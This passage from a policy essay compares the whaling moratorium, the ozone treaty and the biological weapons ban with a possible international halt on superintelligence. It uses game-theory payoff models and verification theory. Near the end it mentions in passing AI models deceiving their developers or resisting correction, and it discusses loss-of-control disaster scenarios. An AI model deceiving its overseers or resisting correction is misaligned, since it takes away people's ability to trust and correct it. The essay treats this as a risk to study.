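Documents that may still exist could help decide between Schneider and Pearce's view and the defenders' reply. If the market was ending whaling, the accounts of the Japanese and Soviet fleets from the early 1980s should show losses on Antarctic minkes, and the companies should have had no plans to replace their ageing ships. If the moratorium stopped a hunt that would have continued, there should be investment plans that were cancelled after the vote. Records of the Japanese government's discussions before it withdrew its objection would show whether ministers were worried about fishing rights or were glad of an excuse to close an industry that needed subsidies.

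Japan's catch fell after it left the Commission, which fits the view that demand was weak. But this is only a partial test, because by leaving Japan also lost the right to issue research permits under the convention, which had been its legal route to the Antarctic. A better test would be to lift the trade restrictions while keeping the present quotas. If Norway's whalers then filled their quota, that would show the restrictions had been holding the industry back. People who want to protect whales are unlikely to try this. Political scientists who study the nonproliferation treaty also struggle to find out what states would have done without it.

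With AI, inspectors could collect the evidence before an agreement took effect, by recording how many chips each company had ordered, which data centres it was building and how large a model it planned to train next. If the companies then cancelled those plans, while companies in countries outside the agreement went ahead with theirs, the agreement would have caused the restraint. If they had already been cutting their orders, the agreement would not have caused those cuts, just as the treaty that allowed 50 ships did not restrain a country that was about to have 45.

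## Does each side gain from holding back? The ozone treaty and the AI race

Whaling was a shrinking business when governments stopped it, but CFCs were not. In the 1980s, CFCs and related chemicals cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and earned their makers billions of dollars. Governments still agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 to end it. The treaty seems to be the best example of rivals agreeing to give up something valuable, but the countries that mattered most gave up fairly little, and the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Its relevance to AI therefore depends on what governments and companies would gain or lose by holding back.

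### From a hypothesis to a ban

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs were drifting up into the stratosphere, where they would release chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because each round of reactions leaves it free to start another. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1971 scientists had estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

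*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), describes how the United States cut its use of CFCs. The country used nearly half of the world's CFCs, many of them in spray cans. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told the Senate that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative", but American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most sprays. The ban cost little because people could easily do without them.

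European governments did nothing comparable. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest makers. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFC sprays too, but the talks stalled. A wider ban would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they had already banned the sprays themselves.

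In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, concluded in a 1986 review that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. DuPont backed international limits the same year. It had made progress on substitutes, its CFC business was not especially profitable, and it expected to do better than foreign companies in a market for new chemicals. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that rivals couldn't move production to places without limits. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed the substitutes in secret.

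The United States went to the final talks in Montreal wanting a 95 per cent cut, and the European Community wanted a freeze. In September 1987 they settled on half. The main terms, including a fund that the members added in 1990, were:

- Rich countries would halve their CFCs by 1998.
- Poorer countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years, and would then have to halve it over the next ten.
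- Members would stop trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.
- Rich countries would pay the extra costs that poorer ones faced in switching to other chemicals.

By 1990 ICI had also seen that it could make money from substitutes, and the European Community, which had resisted deep cuts, pressed for a complete phase-out by 2000.

Every country has since ratified the treaty, and the United Nations Environment Programme says countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it bans. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that emissions from chemicals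 used as industrial raw materials, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Weather affects the size of the ozone hole, so a single year's size is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles in September, though ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the long-term recovery is still on track.

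In 2018, Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported evidence of a serious breach of the treaty. Emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later showed that around half of the rise came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found foam makers there who admitted using the chemical because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their level before the rise.

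The companies were cheating to save on materials, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them. A government that secretly built a superintelligence would be cheating for its own, much larger gain. The treaty also depends on continued monitoring. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO warned in September 2026 that the network for tracking the ozone layer was shrinking.

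### What the United States stood to gain

Before Montreal, officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how far to go. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the argument by finding that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than CFC controls would cost. The EPA reached a similar conclusion. Sunstein reproduces its estimates for the United States, which he takes from the economist Scott Barrett. They are in billions of 1985 dollars:

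| | United States acts alone | All parties act under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Costs** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefits** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Cutting CFCs alone would have returned the United States about 65 dollars for every dollar spent, and cutting them under the treaty about 170. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had no incentive to defect. Many other countries also cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required.

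The estimated benefits depend on projections that run to 2165 and on the EPA's decision to value the health of future Americans almost as highly as that of living ones. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to distant benefits, would make the estimates much smaller. But the estimated benefits were so much larger than the costs that the EPA would have been right to recommend acting alone even if it had overestimated the benefits of doing so fiftyfold.

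*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a critical response on a legal blog to Sunstein's later work on climate change, points out that a country's total costs and benefits are a limited guide to its policy, because organised interests also shape it. In the ozone case, the largest American producer had come to want the treaty, so its interests and the national totals both favoured it.

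If the United States would have gained by acting alone, it is reasonable to ask what the treaty added. The EPA's forecasts of ozone loss show this better than the dollar figures do:

| Forecast loss of ozone | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **By 2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

A ban by the United States alone would have removed about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050 but almost none of the loss expected by 2100, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing. The treaty made the gains last, and it probably required a real sacrifice from the European countries that wanted only a freeze and from poorer countries that were just beginning to use CFCs. The depth of cooperation was therefore considerable for them but much less for the United States, at least in the first round of cuts.

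The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre notes that when the talks began, the negotiators were uncertain about both the damage to the ozone layer and the cost of preventing it. They designed a treaty that they could tighten as they learned more. This is encouraging for AI, since neither government can be sure today what it would gain or lose by holding back.

### How the treaty changed the incentives

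No court or police force can make a state keep a treaty. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving. The usual obstacle is free riding, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. Members could threaten to punish free riders, but punishments tend to hurt the countries that impose them, so threats of very large ones are not credible. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good, because only a large punishment would work in those cases.

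The ozone treaty dealt with this problem through trade restrictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country and a hundred others are each deciding whether to join. The country's trade in refrigerators, spray cans and similar goods is worth 0.5 with each of the others, and switching to substitutes would cost it 10. It loses this trade with non-members if it joins and with members if it stays out.

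- When 30 of the others are members, joining saves 15 in trade, loses 35 and costs 10, so the country is 30 worse off by joining.
- When 80 are members, joining saves 40, loses 10 and costs 10, so the country is 20 better off by joining.

Once membership passes 60, every country wants to join, and each new member gives the others more reason to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how this happened with CFCs, as the market open to countries outside the treaty kept shrinking.

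The fund for poorer countries also helped. If it pays the whole cost of switching in this example, the tipping point falls from 60 members to 50. Barrett thinks the fund helped mainly by extending the effort to poorer countries, because rich members now had to pay for cuts there as well as make their own. It also helped make the threat of trade bans fair. Some poor countries had little interest in the ozone layer, and without the money the bans would have forced them to pay for something that mainly benefited others. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion (Barrett 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*).

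The threat of trade bans was believable because members had their own reason to impose them. If they cut CFCs and kept trading freely, factories would move to countries outside the treaty, and members would lose the business without saving the ozone layer. They never had to impose the bans. When Russia said it could not meet its obligations, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett says this worked.

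So Barrett and Sunstein describe different parts of the same case. A few rich countries gained from cutting CFCs whatever others did. Many of the rest would have done better by free riding, until the treaty made each country want to do what most others were doing. But such a treaty can fail if too few countries join. In the example, if only 40 countries join at first, they will want to leave. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that tying trade to a shared problem produces, at best, this kind of coordination game.

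In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that most treaties do little to change behaviour and that the ozone treaty is not easy to copy. He calls its starting conditions unusually favourable because the damage threatened everyone, the costs were modest, and the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists largely agreed on the causes and that skin cancer was easy for the public to understand.

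Some of these measures could work for AI. If the United States limited its own companies, researchers and investors might move abroad, so it would have a motive to deny its chips and markets to countries outside an agreement. The ozone treaty's members had a similar motive for restricting trade with non-members. But trade bans work slowly, and a government that expected to have superintelligence within a year might accept a year of sanctions.

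### The payoffs of building superintelligence

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple model of the choice between building superintelligence and holding back. It uses five quantities:

- *W* is the value to a country of winning the race with a system it can control.
- *L* is the value of losing the race to a rival that controls its system.
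- *D* is the value of a disaster in which the winner loses control of its system.
- *q* is the chance that whoever wins will lose control.
- The value to each side if nobody builds is 0.

If only one country builds, it wins with probability 1 − *q* and causes a disaster with probability *q*, so its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*. The country that holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD*. If both build and are equally likely to win, each has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *qD*.

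A country that is sure its rival will hold back should also hold back if building alone is worth less than nothing:

(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* < 0

Rearranging this gives *q* > *W*/(*W* − *D*). When this holds, neither side gains by building if the other holds back, but below that threshold each side wants to build even when it knows the other won't.

Let *W* be 10, *L* be −10 and *D* be −90, so that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the payoffs, A's first and then B's, are:

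| *q* = 5% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A prefers 5 to 0, and if B builds, A prefers −4.5 to −14. Both sides build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the payoffs are:

| *q* = 20% | B holds back | B builds |
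|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is a stag hunt. If B holds back, A would lose 10 by building, so A holds back too. If B builds, A builds too, because −18 is better than −26.

Hunter Ash thought that racing made sense unless disaster was much more likely than not. The model gives a threshold of 50 per cent or more only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped to lead the Manhattan Project, reportedly set a much lower threshold when his colleagues worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. In the model, that threshold implies that disaster would be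 more than 300,000 times as bad as winning was good.

The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis has called it probably "non-negligible". If Amodei and Musk think a disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, then in this model they should want to stop as long as everyone else does. Their continued building is consistent with this, because in a stag hunt a player who expects its rivals to build does best by building too.

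### How sure each side has to be

The value of losing, *L*, doesn't appear in the threshold. From this the essay infers that the fear of a rival's victory, however strong, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still affects how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. With the 20 per cent table, holding back is the better choice if A thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that B will do the same. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, A would need to be about 71 per cent sure. The confidence needed changes with the danger as follows:

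| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if *L* = −10 | Confidence needed if *L* = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| **12%** | 81% | 93% |
| **20%** | 44% | 71% |
| **30%** | 26% | 51% |
| **50%** | 11% | 27% |

The more dangerous superintelligence is, the less a government has to trust its rival. Just above the threshold, though, a stag hunt is hardly easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, because a small doubt about the rival can restart the race. One of the essay's readers suggested that losing might be fairly mild, since the winner would probably share many of the loser's values and would be unlikely to destroy it. If leaders believed that, they would need even less assurance than in the middle column of the table, but Washington and Beijing don't seem to believe it of each other.

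The model also leaves out the effect of racing on the danger. Suppose a country building alone can take its time and has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, but two countries racing each other cut corners and raise the chance to 20 per cent. If B builds and A holds back, A can expect −14. If both build, A can expect −18, so it does better to let B go ahead. But if B holds back, A gets 5 by building. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Each would try to convince the other that it will never stop, and might loudly claim to be ahead. If losing were worth −50, however, A would build even if B did.

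### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose that A thinks the chance of disaster is 5 per cent and B thinks it is 20 per cent. A wants to build regardless of what B does. B would prefer that neither side built, but it builds too because it knows A will. The more optimistic side therefore decides the outcome. Even if A is as cautious as B, B may still build if it wrongly believes that A is an optimist.

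B could change A's mind about the risk, as the scientific reviews of the 1980s helped change minds in Europe. If A's estimate rose above 10 per cent, both sides would be in a stag hunt. B could also pay A to hold back. A expects to gain 5 by building alone, while B expects to lose 18 if both build, so there is room for a deal in which B gives A something worth more than 5, provided they can agree on what things are worth and B can stop paying if A cheats. The ozone fund worked similarly. Some poorer countries didn't think cutting CFCs was worth the cost to them, so richer countries that cared more paid the difference.

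A third possibility is a penalty. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, A no longer gains by building alone if the expected penalty is above 5. A penalty of 5 is half the value of winning, which is a great deal if winning means becoming the world's dominant power.

### Large peaceful gains

In the tables above, winning is good for one side exactly to the extent that losing is bad for the other. But a controlled superintelligence might also cure diseases and make everyone richer. Suppose that these peaceful gains are worth 10 to each side, whoever wins. Then *W* rises to 20, *L* rises to 0, and *D* remains −90. The game now depends on the chance of disaster in three ways:

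- Below 10 per cent, both sides do better if both build than if neither does, so neither wants a treaty.
- Between 10 and about 18 per cent, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above about 18 per cent, it is a stag hunt.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that a pause would suit everyone. Matthew Barnett replied to optimists about coordination that companies may be racing because the risk seems worth taking, which fits the lowest of these ranges. Some people also put *W* far higher. One reader of the essay argued that the value of winning might exceed the harm of a disaster, since the winner could shape the whole future of civilisation. The same reader added that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live much longer than anyone has. If *W* were 90, the threshold would be 50 per cent, which is Ash's figure.

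But a pause doesn't have to mean giving up the gains for good, so it may be a mistake to value holding back at 0. If the two sides wait until researchers have cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 per cent, and then both build, waiting is worth an expected 5 to each side, counting the peaceful gains but not the effects of the delay. The threshold above which nobody wants to break ranks then falls from about 18 to about 14 per cent. The delay would harm people who are ill or old now, and how much depends on how long the safety work takes.

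Making more CFCs offered no comparable benefit, such as a cure for cancer, and substitutes soon provided most of what people had used them for. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those substitutes would be systems that are excellent at particular tasks, such as designing drugs, without being generally superhuman. If these could provide most of the peaceful gains, *W* would be closer to the value of military victory alone, and each side would give up much less by halting the development of superintelligence.

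### Who would pay for a disaster

Companies are building the most advanced AI systems, and a company's payoffs can differ from its country's. Barnett argues that a reckless company would suffer the harm too, which is true if a superintelligence kills everyone. But if a disaster killed a million people and bankrupted the company, its owners would lose their investment and most of the harm would fall on others.

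Suppose the company's *W* is 10 and it would also lose 10 in a disaster, while the country would still lose 90. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, building alone is worth 6 to the company and −10 to the country. The company's threshold is 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the country. A government could then be in a stag hunt while its companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and company heads' promises to stop if others stopped would be unreliable without a law to enforce them. A government could narrow the gap by making companies liable for the harm they cause, although no company could pay for a disaster on that scale.

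The history of CFCs suggests that companies can come to support a ban without bearing the harm it would prevent. DuPont did not have to pay for the skin cancers CFCs caused, but it changed its position when American rules had already limited its sales at home and a ban promised it a new market. By the same logic, an AI company would be more likely to support a halt to superintelligence if it expected to sell a great deal of safer AI afterwards. A company that had staked its future on building superintelligence first would have much less reason to.

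### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion to the philosophy teacher's by a different route. They start from what advocates of racing believe, namely that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Then they argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous:

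1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence, so they might attack it before it was finished. Keeping it secret would be very hard, and if spies could get in, rivals could copy the work and erase the lead.
2. A superintelligence could overturn the military balance only if its abilities grew very fast, and fast growth would leave the least time to learn how to control it.
3. Even if the winner kept control, a few people would hold overwhelming power at home, and an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

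Katzke and Futerman infer that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the side it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore argue that a treaty could work with far from perfect inspections and would probably need little enforcement.

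This relies heavily on the chosen payoffs. An earlier example in the same paper leads to a different answer. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and regards a Chinese victory as at least as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. An inspection system that gave 60 per cent confidence would be either ample or useless, depending on which example is closer to the truth.

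The paper's strongest point is that the threat of war changes the payoffs in much the same way as the ozone treaty's trade bans. In the first table, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent and building alone is worth 5. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival attacks, and the resulting war lowers the builder's payoff by 60, building alone is no longer worthwhile. The rival is trying to survive, so it has its own reason to carry out the threat, just as the treaty's members had theirs. But the threat is dangerous, because it works only if the rival is prepared to start a war.

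The third danger, that a few people gain overwhelming power, is a weaker reason for restraint. Ordinary citizens may lose if that happens, but the model depends on the payoffs of the people who decide. Those who expect to be among the powerful few might see it as a benefit of winning.

Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Barrett about the purpose of a treaty. Barrett expects a treaty to change the payoffs through rewards and penalties. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could do this when a state's survival is at stake, and they think the payoffs don't need changing because they already favour restraint. If the danger is clearly above the threshold, Katzke and Futerman are right that assurance is the main thing missing. If the danger is below the threshold, or if one of the governments thinks it is, a treaty without penalties or payments would fail.

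### What would show whose payoffs are like ozone's

Sunstein's account of the United States relies on a comparison that officials made between the costs of controlling CFCs and the benefits to Americans. The equivalent for AI would be estimates of what a government would gain by limiting superintelligence alone and what it would gain if its rivals did the same. The first estimate would depend on how much of the danger comes from its own companies. If they were far ahead, stopping them would remove most of the danger at first and gain time, as an American ban on CFCs would have done until 2050. If their rivals were close behind, stopping the companies would remove very little of the danger, and the benefit would come almost entirely from a treaty.

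The chance of disaster is harder to estimate than the effect of CFCs was. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites, and they could test the chemistry in a laboratory. Nobody can measure *q* that way, because no superintelligence exists. Experiments on existing systems can still inform estimates, which should rise if models increasingly deceive their developers or resist correction as they become more capable, and fall if methods of control keep working as models improve. For the game to become a stag hunt, Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that the chance is above its own threshold and that the other believes it too. Joint research, or at least research that both governments trusted, would help more than a confident estimate from either side.

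Companies' finances would help show whether they stand to gain from holding back. If the leading ones earned most of their profits from systems that a treaty would still allow, they would be in a position like DuPont's in 1986. If investors valued them mainly for the chance of building superintelligence first, a halt would wipe out much of that value. It would also be informative if a company began to lobby for binding limits on its own most advanced work, as DuPont did with CFCs, and invested in alternatives before anyone forced it to.

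Governments could test one another's intentions with a conditional offer. Barrett points out that a treaty normally takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it, so a government can sign without risking being the only one to hold back. A government in a stag hunt should be glad to sign a halt on those terms. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might also sign while planning to cheat, so a signature alone would be weak evidence of its intentions. But it would have good reason to oppose inspections and penalties, because they would take away the gain from cheating. Governments could therefore probably learn more about one another's payoffs by negotiating those two clauses than from their leaders' public statements.

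## Can cheating be detected? The ban on biological weapons and AI

A government willing to hold back if its rivals do still needs a way to check that they are holding back. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide one. Nearly every country has since joined the treaty, yet for its first seventeen years in force, one of its most powerful members ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

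### An American decision and a short treaty

In the 1960s the United States kept stocks of anthrax and the agents of several other diseases for use in war. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research.

Nixon's advisers thought germs made poor weapons because they take days to act and whom they reach depends on the weather. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it didn't need germs to deter one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that biological weapons might one day let a poor country kill as many people as a nuclear power could, so Americans would be safer if nobody perfected them. On this reasoning, it made sense for the United States to give them up even if no other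 country did, as it did with CFC sprays a few years later.

Nixon's decision made a treaty easier to reach. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Armies valued chemical weapons more, and governments would not renounce them without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, make or stockpile microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to make vaccines but not weapons, and the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

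### The Soviet programme

In 1973, a year after signing the ban, Soviet leaders secretly approved a larger weapons programme. They placed much of it in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that did some real medical work as a cover. At its height the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and bred bacteria that common antibiotics could not kill.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten bad meat. The American government accused Moscow of breaking the ban, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists, including Meselson, came to find the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 Meselson and his colleagues went there and found that, on one particular day, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

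By then, defectors had exposed the programme, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts. The convention had no procedure that could have found it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it and ordered the programme to stop. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States still accuses it of keeping an offensive programme.

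The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its word. Many Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating too. Alibek said he believed it himself until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the work had stopped. The United States had given up its weapons 22 years earlier but had never been able to prove it, so its restraint did not give the Soviets the reassurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

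### How well the ban has worked

The ban on biological weapons has done well across its membership as a whole. It now has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026), and investigators have uncovered large secret programmes in only a few countries. But one of the two superpowers cheated for about two decades. The superpowers' record is more relevant to an agreement on superintelligence, which would depend mainly on the few states able to build it.

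Another explanation for the good record is that biological weapons are hard to make and use. Makers have to grow a microbe in bulk, keep it alive in storage and turn it into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs, which takes years of practice. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993 and killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve gas.

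If most governments kept the ban because they had little use for biological weapons, it required little change from them, and their compliance is weak evidence about whether governments would keep a ban on a technology that everybody wants. The Soviet programme is better evidence, because the Soviet government wanted the weapons and pursued them despite the ban.

The cheating seems to have gained the Soviet Union very little, though. It never used the weapons against its rivals, and the nuclear balance did not change, so not knowing for seventeen years did Americans little harm. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive, failing to detect a secret AI project for even one year could be disastrous.

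### Three decades of talks about inspection

After the Soviet programme came to light, members tried to add inspections. Government experts listed possible methods in the early 1990s, and from 1995 diplomats drafted a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits, including short-notice investigations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American defensive research and drug companies' secrets. Both objections can be true of the same visit. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a cheat could clean them before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would then see a company's methods and learn nothing about weapons. That September, American newspapers revealed that the government had secretly built a copy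 of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts, to study the threat. Inspectors would have found it hard to tell such defensive work from a violation.

In 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. AI could compare satellite images, equipment purchases and scientific papers far faster than people can, which might help inspectors choose where to go. It could not show what happens inside a closed laboratory, and governments would first have to agree on whose software to trust.

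The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the working group met again in Geneva in December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told it that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years but still had no way to verify compliance. Some people want a separate agreement to stop anyone using AI to make such weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls these proposals "disconnected from reality".

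### Inspections that reveal too much

The American objections of 2001 reflect the conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. In their model one state, B, has promised not to build a weapon, and another, A, tries to check. B can make a secret attempt:

- The attempt costs B *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
- A notices the attempt with probability *τ*, and also finds out if the attempt succeeds.
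- *S* is what the agreement is worth to B, which B loses if A finds out.
- *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A had caught and punished it.

If we ignore the discount that people apply to the future, B keeps its promise when:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and costs 1, that the agreement is worth 10 and that *G* is 60. A then needs at least a 44 per cent chance of noticing an attempt. If *G* is 90, A needs at least a 78 per cent chance, so a more valuable weapon requires closer inspections.

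But closer inspections may also show A where B's air defences are, or how few working tanks it has. If A learns enough, it will gain more by using this knowledge against B than by keeping the agreement, so B refuses to allow such close inspections. If B can safely allow only a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating and A needs a 44 per cent chance, they cannot make a deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race.

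Iraq is their clearest example. It had no banned weapons by 1996, and the United States would probably have left it alone if Iraq could have proved this. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the agency that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded his life. The CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspections to contact people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, but American officials took this as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

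Agreements have been easier when states could check compliance from a distance. In the 1920s the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because each ship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies could count it. They failed to limit aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain feared that they would also discover how few weapons it had, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos.

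Negotiators can also look for a test that reveals less. The missiles that the 1987 treaty eliminated were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. The United States demanded the right to inspect any missile site at any time, until its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The two sides settled for more limited inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

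The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however valuable the weapon was. A would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, and both sides would meanwhile have saved the money they would have spent on the race. That would undercut Aschenbrenner's claim that the prize in AI is too large for a treaty. For this to apply to AI, a country that had paused would have to be able to restart as quickly as if it had never stopped. It could do so if it kept its researchers together and its chips in working order, but that would also make it easier to break out of the agreement.

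### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over inspections came early in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

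If, to use invented numbers, there had been 100 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have had a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits a 31 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but no number of visits that Moscow would accept could have made detection certain. Each visit would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. As Daley says, the choice of three or seven visits was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

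Better instruments eventually made cheating easier to detect, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations now picks up underground explosions far smaller than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Despite this, the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, has not taken effect because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it.

### What chemical weapons inspectors can do

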